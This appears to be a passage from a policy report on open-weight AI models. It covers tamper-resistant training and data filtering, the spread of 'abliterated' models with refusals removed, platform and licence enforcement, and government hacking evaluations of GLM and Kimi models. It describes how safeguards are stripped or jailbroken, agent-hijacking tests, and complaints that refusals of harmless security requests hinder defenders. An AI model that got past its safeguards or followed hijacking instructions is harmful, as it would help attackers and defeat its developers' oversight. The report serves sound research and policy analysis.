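These methods tend to perform much worse under later attacks than their published claims suggest. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the defences, the best last for several hundred steps. The gap is smaller than it looks because each step uses several examples. If a step uses sixteen, 10,000 examples make 625 steps. Even so, fine-tuning for several hundred steps is quick and takes little compute.

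Making a model withstand more fine-tuning tends to significantly reduce its general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison for this reason, and because it was expensive and delicate to run. A developer competing for customers is unlikely to accept a noticeably worse model to delay an attacker by a few hours.

Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could train against a wider variety of attacks, for longer, or from the start of pretraining. They accept that any method applied after pretraining may be fundamentally limited in how deeply it can remove knowledge. They are not sure that anybody can make a model tamper-resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

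The survey by Casper and colleagues, first published in October 2025, lists 16 open problems, including much of the basic work on comparing defences. No study had tested all the main types of tamper-resistant training against one another, and researchers had no standard set of attacks for testing them. Gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Developers have done more since then, including Thinking Machines with Inkling. Casper and O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, so the survey's fairly hopeful view of filtering is not an independent endorsement.

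### Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI applied data removal to a much larger model and a different danger. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on its product site, Kimi, as a version of Kimi K3 with far more training added after pretraining. The company had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as this extra training grew, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). It traced the rise to security material in the general data from a middle stage of training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success.

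Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. K3 presumably retained whatever it had learned about hacking in its original pretraining. In this respect the experiment was weaker than *Deep Ignorance*, whose filtered models were never trained on the removed documents.

The company then compared the released model with a similar one that had kept the security material. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to produce an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores for the two versions and for two other open-weight models:

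| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material kept | 90.5% |

The new training raised the score by 57 points over K3 when it included the security material, and by almost 48 points when it did not. Removing the material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase, and most of the improvement in hacking came with the general training that Moonshot wanted to keep.

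The same numbers can also be read more favourably, because removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The version with that material passed over 90% of the tasks, so the test may be too easy to show the removal's full effect. The removal also moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of DeepSeek's open-weight model to behind it on this test.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed models, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The aim is modest because it would allow a release that greatly increased the cyber capability anyone can download, as long as some closed model was more capable.

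Moonshot's benchmark is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. They can run their own tests on the published weights, however, and the results suggest that the model kept a great deal of hacking skill. In July, K3 was well behind the leaders when British and American government testers assessed it on ExploitBench for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that K3.1 Pro later did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks.

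Maier mentions no test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. There is reason to expect that it would, since a model that already solves 81% of the tasks has little left to learn. Training material would also be much easier to find than in the biology case, because security researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of flaws after repairing them. However, some of the lost skill came from practice on reinforcement learning tasks, which are harder to set up than a collection of documents. Only an experiment could settle how much of the skill an attacker could recover.

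### Can a developer remove a dangerous skill and keep the useful ones?

*Deep Ignorance* offers a partial explanation of why filtering works only in some cases. Its authors suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. They doubt that it can remove general tendencies, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. In two other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models that had seen it.

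Dangerous knowledge is easiest to separate from general ability in biology. A model cannot work out by general reasoning which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus. The result has to be in its training data, and relatively few documents contain it. A developer can remove those documents and still have a model that writes well, codes and passes most school exams.

Even in biology, filtering training data may not fully separate dangerous knowledge from ordinary knowledge. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models pieced together facts that no single training document stated. A very capable model might do the same with the ordinary biology that a filter lets through. Casper and colleagues also cite work on narrower scientific topics where filtering did not produce a lasting safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA sequences, left out the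 genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, but other researchers later found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing ability.

Cyberattack skills are much harder to separate from useful ones. A security flaw is usually a programming mistake, and good programmers and attackers both need to find mistakes, understand how a large program behaves and test what happens when something goes wrong. Kimi K3.1 Pro's original training tasks included security exercises, so Maier slightly overstates the case in writing that nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. But the model remained very good at hacking after Moonshot removed those exercises.

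Some parts of hacking depend on specific knowledge, such as the tricks for getting past a particular operating system's defences. The 9.5 points that Moonshot removed may largely reflect such knowledge. Removing more would probably mean removing some general coding ability, which is what many customers mainly want from these models. It would also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, and a model that cannot find flaws is no use for that. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also limiting defence.

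Chemical weapons probably resemble biological ones, because making them depends on particular compounds and procedures. O'Brien and colleagues expect their approach to carry over to other fields, though they tested it only on biology. Mass manipulation looks more like the cyber case, or even harder to filter. It relies on writing persuasively, understanding what an audience cares about and adjusting the message to suit it. A developer could hardly filter out those skills and still have a language model that people want to use.

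## What do hosting platforms, licences and users enforce?

Someone who removes a model's refusals can upload the result, so others can download it without repeating the work. Hosting platforms can refuse to carry these models and licences can forbid people to make them, which could partly make up for the weakness of safeguards built into the weights. Hugging Face, the largest platform, has rules against the most dangerous uploads but applies them unevenly. Licence terms achieve even less, because somebody has to find the person who broke them and take action.

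### How a stripped model spreads

A stripped model usually first appears on Hugging Face, where its maker labels it "abliterated" or "uncensored" so that others can find it. Other users compress it to run on a laptop and upload the smaller files under their own accounts. Copies reach other sites, including registries that let users download and start a model with a single command. Programmers build the model into chatbots and other applications, and some companies run it on their own servers and sell access.

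The AI security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, followed this chain from January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Mostly different people did the stripping and the compressing. More than a thousand accounts had stripped a model, and 61% of them had published only one, while three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies.

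At each step, somebody could refuse to carry the model:

| Step | Who could refuse | How people could get round the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Upload of the stripped model | The hosting platform | Upload it elsewhere, or without an obvious label |
| Compression | The few accounts that make most copies; the platform | Make the same files with automated tools |
| Listing in a ready-to-run registry | The registry's operator | Download the file directly and set it up by hand |
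| Building it into an application | The site that hosts the code, such as GitHub | Host the code elsewhere |
| Selling access | The service, its cloud provider, the companies that process its payments | Run the model at home |

10a Labs considers compression the narrowest point in the chain, but other people could easily replace the accounts that do most of it. One of the three largest accounts has already disappeared from Hugging Face, for reasons 10a Labs does not give, and the firm says copies of the account's 936 files still circulate.

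Making stripped models less convenient might do more, because people who build applications with them seem to use whatever is easiest to install. The number of new GitHub projects using stripped models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. The rise began months before a surge in the supply of these models, and coincided with the growth of a registry of ready-to-run models. In their instructions, 43% of the projects mention that registry and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. AI coding assistants also made all kinds of software easier to write in the same period, so the registry probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

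When one site removes models, users can also move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Its users re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face in an organised archiving effort, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Payment processors have power over a business that takes card payments, but little over a volunteer who gives files away.

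Text models spread between platforms too. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified uncensored models on Hugging Face, then searched five other platforms for them and found a third. After they reported this, two of the platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to improve their services.

### How many there are and what people do with them

Estimates of the number of stripped models depend on what researchers count. The NPR reporter Huo Jingnan put the number of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WYSU, 2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studied 8,608 models with altered safeguards. 10a Labs counted 12,360, including merged models and 178 datasets for harmful training. It also found that makers published about 89 original stripped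 models a month before an automated tool appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models by spring 2025, but their definition covered any model without proper safeguards, including some that never had any. This affects the download totals most. By their figures, the ten most popular models account for nearly half of all downloads, and several of those are ordinary base models from Mistral and EleutherAI. The totals therefore greatly overstate demand for models whose safeguards somebody has removed. Downloads are also concentrated among a few providers. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers had over 60% of downloads.

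Many of these models still refuse some requests. In tests by Lin and colleagues, uncensored models answered 69% of harmful prompts, compared with 23% for ordinary models. Most uncensored models seem to serve purposes other than severe harm. Only 413 of the 11,598 models, under 4%, advertised skill at offensive cybersecurity. Of the 52 web services the team found running uncensored models, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

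10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 GitHub projects that use stripped models as explicitly malicious, while Lin and colleagues found that 14 of 229 such projects, or 6%, were built for malicious services. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review each project by hand. 10a Labs used an AI classifier without checking its accuracy against human judgement, and labelled all the rest "ambiguous". The true share may well have grown between the two studies, but the 25% figure needs more caution.

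### Hugging Face's policy and record

Hugging Face's content policy forbids material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces this wording in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", and Hugging Face can remove the files or close the account. It can also act case by case against material outside the policy's listed categories.

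The clause on hacking doesn't cover removing refusals, so the platform may allow a general-purpose model with its refusals removed even though it prohibits models designed for hacking. But that general-purpose model may be just as good at writing malicious code as one with "cyber" in its name. If the platform judges what a model is designed for by how its maker advertises it, an uploader can comply by choosing a name that doesn't suggest hacking.

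The platform does not apply even this narrow rule consistently. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported for the news site Transformer that in July the platform carried more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October it took down a stripped version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that an account had openly marketed for offensive cyber operations. The same account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which it claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests, to anyone who accepted its conditions. A different account described its own GLM-5.3 version as built for offensive cybersecurity, and said tests had shown it producing working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. On a plain reading, that upload breaks the policy. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed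 one such model and left others up.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, which makes versions with its safeguards removed more worrying than most. However, they also got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques, so for this model, a copy without them mainly saves an attacker some trouble.

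Enforcement is uneven partly because Hugging Face relies on its users to report violations. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion, which might deter people who don't want to confront the uploader publicly. Lin and colleagues say that the platform had flagged 16.5% of the uncensored models as breaking its policy. They based this on the "Not For All Audiences" tag, which Hugging Face describes as a way to spare people violent and sexual content they did not ask for. Uploaders can add this tag to a model's description themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of enforcement. Tagged models also remain available.

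The platform could search for stripped models itself. Lin and colleagues found such models with software that read public model descriptions and traced which models and datasets each model came from. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. If such searches led to removals, many uploaders would stop using obvious labels. The searches would then be less effective, but casual users would also find the models less easily.

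A more explicit rule might not be enough, since enforcement is patchy even where the policy is clear. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. These models should have been an obvious target for removal, because the company's *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as a central value.

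GitHub, which hosts code for removing models' safeguards and for using the resulting models, is more openly permissive. It lets users post material that could serve both attack and defence, because security researchers learn from it, but says it may restrict such material in rare cases of very widespread abuse. It bans projects designed to use AI for sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how its maker markets it.

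In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the platform would stay open to models "from every model builder" and suggested that Nvidia's engineers could help improve its safety and model evaluation, but did not mention its content rules. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows a version of those rules dated April 2025 and records no change up to 21 October 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. The purchase could eventually push policy either way, because Nvidia has more money for moderators and a more valuable reputation to protect, but also sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models.

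### What licences forbid, and who could sue

A licence sets the terms on which others may use a developer's weights. Under a permissive licence such as MIT, which DeepSeek chose for its R1 model, anyone may use, change, share and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. The licence does not forbid any particular uses, so the developer would have no grounds to sue someone for removing the model's safeguards. Using the model to break into a bank would be a crime, but it would not breach the licence.

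Other licences restrict use. Responsible AI Licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, list forbidden uses and require anyone who shares a modified version to pass the restrictions on. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its Llama models, and the policy for Llama 3.2 forbids intentionally removing safety measures. People still remove them from Llama models, which make up 52% of the stripped models that 10a Labs could trace to a known Western model family.

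Restrictions have nevertheless become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models under unrestricted licences have been losing share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to models whose licences include acceptable-use policies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that all ten leading developers it examined published such a policy, but only three disclosed how they enforced it.

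The developer is normally the one who can sue over a breach of its licence, whether by a user or by someone who redistributes the model. It would first have to identify the person, who may be anonymous and live in another country. It would then have to show that the person had accepted the terms, or that copyright protects the weights, which is uncertain because an automated process produces them. Even if the developer won, a hobbyist might be unable to pay damages. The victim of a cyberattack usually can't sue under the licence, because it is an agreement between the developer and the user. The victim would have to rely on general law against the attacker or, with more difficulty, against a company that helped to distribute the model.

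A copyright complaint to the platform is cheaper than a lawsuit. Under Hugging Face's policy, a rights holder can send a takedown notice. If the uploader files a valid objection, the rights holder has 14 US business days to take legal action. In March 2023, Meta used a takedown notice to have GitHub remove a program for downloading the leaked LLaMA weights. The weights continued to circulate through file-sharing networks.

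Platforms occasionally enforce other people's terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a co-founder of the platform justified one removal partly by saying that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software behind the model. The platform still hosted models that did much the same with Joe Biden's voice.

Commercial services also break licences. Lin and colleagues identified 98 uncensored models behind the web services they studied and found that 25 had licences barring the services' commercial use of them. These businesses are easier to find than an anonymous hobbyist and many have paying customers, so a developer would have a better chance of enforcing a licence against them. But the terms they broke protect the developer's income, and a developer who sued might settle for a fee.

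### The argument over removing refusals

People who remove refusals from models often think they are fixing a fault, because refusals of harmless requests can seriously hinder security work. Hugging Face had this problem when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, because it had to submit large amounts of real attack material, as Boudier explains in *Be Ready Before the Attack* (2026). A researcher at a counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might likewise want a model that can simulate a terrorist attack.

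The developer of a popular tool for stripping models also objects, on political grounds, that a "very small set of entities" decides what a model may say. He fears that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power. He compares an AI system to a search engine and thinks criminals will use it as they use other tools. He has said he is working to keep his tool available if platforms remove stripped models.

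Those who want tighter distribution mostly accept that such models have legitimate uses. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that they help professionals investigate flaws. But he told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals removing safeguards themselves is different from a platform offering the results to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, especially as the maker loses control after publication. NPR's examples of the risk include someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a stripping tool to another who wanted help with scam calls.

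In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose letting developers release less capable models freely and imposing stricter conditions on more capable ones. Some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove models' refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly favours finding ways to customise models without removing all their safeguards.

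Much of this disagreement depends on how many people would give up if they could not download a model with its refusals already stripped out. Stripping a small model now takes a few minutes on a cheap laptop, so a ban on sharing stripped small models would stop only people unwilling to do that themselves. The largest models require much more expensive equipment and also have the most dangerous capabilities. A platform that wanted to restrict distribution with the least harm to researchers could therefore start with stripped versions of the strongest models.

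Researchers do need unrestricted models, but not necessarily ones whose safeguards have been removed. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used after the break-in, had refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so a defender could use it as published. Closed developers could also meet much of the need by giving verified defenders access to less restricted versions, though this would not satisfy anyone who objects to companies deciding who qualifies.

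### Safety tools that anyone can install

Some developers and volunteers respond by sharing filters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks each message against rules that an operator writes in ordinary language and can change without retraining the filter. ROOST, a non-profit founded in 2025 to provide free online safety tools, worked with OpenAI on the release and set up a community where users of such models can share what works. In 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight filter that checks text and images against written rules. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, which would make it cheap enough for a small company to run on every request.

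These filters can protect a model whose safety training is weak or has been removed, as well as one that was carefully trained. A school could run one in front of a homework assistant, and a start-up that unknowingly chose a model with weakened refusals could use one to block many harmful answers. A hosting company could also require its customers to use one. But somebody planning an attack at home will not install a filter, and neither will a company whose customers pay for a model that never refuses.

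## What have government institutes found when they test open-weight models?

Government institutes tested the leading open-weight models of 2026 mainly for their ability to hack. They found the models were several months behind the best closed ones, and that their safeguards rarely hindered building an attack. By December, one open-weight model could attack simulated company networks about as well as a leading closed model from June.

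Most of these results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government. Neither can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so their findings are mainly useful as warnings to defenders and as evidence for policymakers.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's evaluators downloaded them from Hugging Face, as any member of the public could, and ran the model on their own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests run through Z.ai's paid service, or another company's, might give different results, especially on safeguards. Such services can add their own filters. The evaluators used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers.

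A model can do badly on a test because the testers set it up wrongly. On CAISI's own mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a set of formatting instructions from Z.ai. To guard against such errors, the evaluators repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, and reproduced the company's scores.

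The capability tests covered mathematics, science, software engineering and hacking. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 came within about two points of the best American models. It did much worse on PortBench, CAISI's own private test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2's programs passed 41.7% of the checks, against 80.1% for Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic first gave only to selected security teams.

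Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Part of the disagreement may be because developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, but not on a private one. The mathematics tests were too easy to separate the leading models, which all scored 95% or more.

For hacking, CAISI used two main tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench, which contains 41 security flaws in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives an unpatched copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test software then runs the attack and checks for 16 capabilities, called flags. The lowest flags are for reaching the faulty code or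 crashing the program. Higher ones are for reading and changing memory that should be off limits, or taking control of what the program does next. The highest is for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose. The score is the share of all available flags that the model captures, so a model can get a respectable score without completing an attack.

The other test uses capture-the-flag challenges, a common form of hacking practice. The organiser hides secret text in a deliberately vulnerable program, and the hacker proves a break-in by producing that text. CAISI's collection, CTF-Archive, contains 285 difficult challenges from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. Models receive no credit for partial progress.

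| Model | ExploitBench flags captured | Capture-the-flag challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off but left every model's trained-in refusals in place. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, and an ordinary customer of the closed models would have got less help. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

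To test safeguards, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as a self-hosting user would. It sent 30 requests for help with hacking, each for an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreak, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

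GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages on each, and it never refused to continue. The tasks involved building attacks on a browser engine. They stated no criminal purpose, but a real attacker wouldn't need to state one either. Security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that refused it outright would be of little use to them.

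GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting.

In the most reassuring result, none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks took over GLM-5.2. In these attacks, an outsider hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads. Resistance to them protects people who use the model as an assistant, but does not restrain a user who wants to do harm.

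### The combined capability scale

CAISI also combines its results on a single scale, on which a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. The method, item response theory, comes from the study of human exams. It uses the record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In CAISI's version, AI models take the place of the students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's probability *p* of success is:

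*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), work out as e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out when one divides their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. With that difference in points, the formula becomes:

odds ratio = 10^(difference / 400)

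Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task. Its odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. For a model rated 200 points higher, the odds are multiplied by 10^(200/400), or about 3.16, which gives 0.79. That is a chance of 0.79 / 1.79, or about 44%. The same 200 points would raise a 2% chance only to about 6%, and a 90% chance to about 97%.

The scale lets testers compare models that were given different tests, which is useful when old tests keep being replaced with harder ones. But it gives each model a single score for hacking ability, and its formula implies that the model with the higher score should have a better chance on every task. In CAISI's own results, GPT-5.5 solved more capture-the-flag challenges than Mythos Preview but captured far fewer ExploitBench flags, so the ranking of two such models can depend on the mix of tests. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts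 results well, and it is probably good enough for following a trend over many months. The scale does not show the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI tested it together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, which is available on NIST's website. They ran only a small selection of hacking tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

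The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, far below the American average but above GLM-5.2's 24.4% in the same comparison. The gap with the leading models was starkest at the highest level of attack, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the leading models achieved on 20 on average. All of Kimi K3's points came from partial attacks. A skilled person might be able to finish some of them, but someone who relied on the model for the whole job would not have had an attack that gave full control.

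ExploitBench tests one part of an attack, so the institutes also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sections, and the model must complete a chain of 32 steps to steal data from it. The evaluators gave the model a foothold inside the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain.

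TechInformed, a technology news site, describes the stages. The model first explores the network and attacks a web application. It then steals login details, moves from machine to machine and figures out how unfamiliar software works. Near the end, it compromises the system the company uses to build its own software, and finally copies out the data.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Full completions |
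|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given in the joint assessment |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the two most reliable |

TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 therefore probably means completing less than half the work.

From the one full completion, the institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the test network had no defenders or security software, that the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, and that the designers had ensured there was a route to the data. In a real company, nine noisy failures might well alert somebody before the tenth attempt. But an attacker who can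 cheaply try hundreds of companies may accept a low success rate.

Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than at general tasks, and The Decoder suggests a possible reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. This explanation fits the scores but is only a conjecture.

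### Conflicting scores for GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September 2026. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, whose own tests also showed strong hacking ability. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) that CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at about 9.8 out of 16, or 61%, on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's July report. Differences in counting may account for some of the rise, but it is still very large for two models released about two months apart.

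Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, ran the same test and at first got almost the opposite result. On 2 October it had reported, after testing GLM-5.2, that the ability to write advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it then tested GLM-5.3 in the same way, the newer model scored 0.61 out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80.

The Japanese evaluators found the reason in the records. In 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades attacks, so it got no credit for anything it might have written. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software turned on the model's reasoning and passed its earlier reasoning back to it. After that, the two GLM models called the grading tool in every task, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. 日本時事新聞 notes that the institute could not say how much each change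 had contributed.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Attempts behind the GLM-5.3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21.4% | About 61% | Best of three |
| Z.ai | – | 54.4% | Three, with results pooled |
| Japan, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | One |
| Japan, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | One |

The Z.ai figure comes from the company's model page for *GLM-5.3*, which describes giving the model credit for every capability it showed across three runs of a task. The three testers' results broadly agree after correcting the Japanese settings and allowing for the number of attempts. The uncorrected score was too low by a factor of almost fourteen. The evaluators could tell that something was wrong because the new model seemed much worse than the old one. If the error had only halved the score, the result would have looked far more plausible. Evaluators can catch such mistakes with little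 effort by first reproducing some of the developer's published results, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the top tier of attack on eight flaws and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. GLM-5.2 reached the top tier on none and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The full set of 41 tasks took 74 hours of running time and would have cost about $679 at Z.ai's prices.

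日本時事新聞 also reports the Japanese institute's cautions, most of which apply to anyone's ExploitBench results. The test runs V8 without the other protections of a real browser, so taking over the engine is not the same as taking over someone's computer. All the flaws are publicly known, and the model's training data may have included analyses of them or even working attacks. The test therefore can't show whether the model could find an undiscovered flaw. The institute added that a model might still have an ability that its tests did not reveal, because attackers can give an open-weight model other tools and information.

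### How many months behind?

The British institute, AISI, measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the months between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open-weight model that performs about as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. AISI's earlier, unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025 had put it at six to ten months.

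Part of the estimate comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight require more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

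The upper end of the range comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it came out, so the headline range slightly understates how far DeepSeek lags. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also notes that a model may stall because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

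AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Barry, writing from outside government, reached a similar estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

Price also affects what an attacker can do with a weaker model. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help a great deal with steps that a model occasionally completes, though not with steps it can never complete.

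AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models. How long they have is uncertain because progress is uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate of the gap whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

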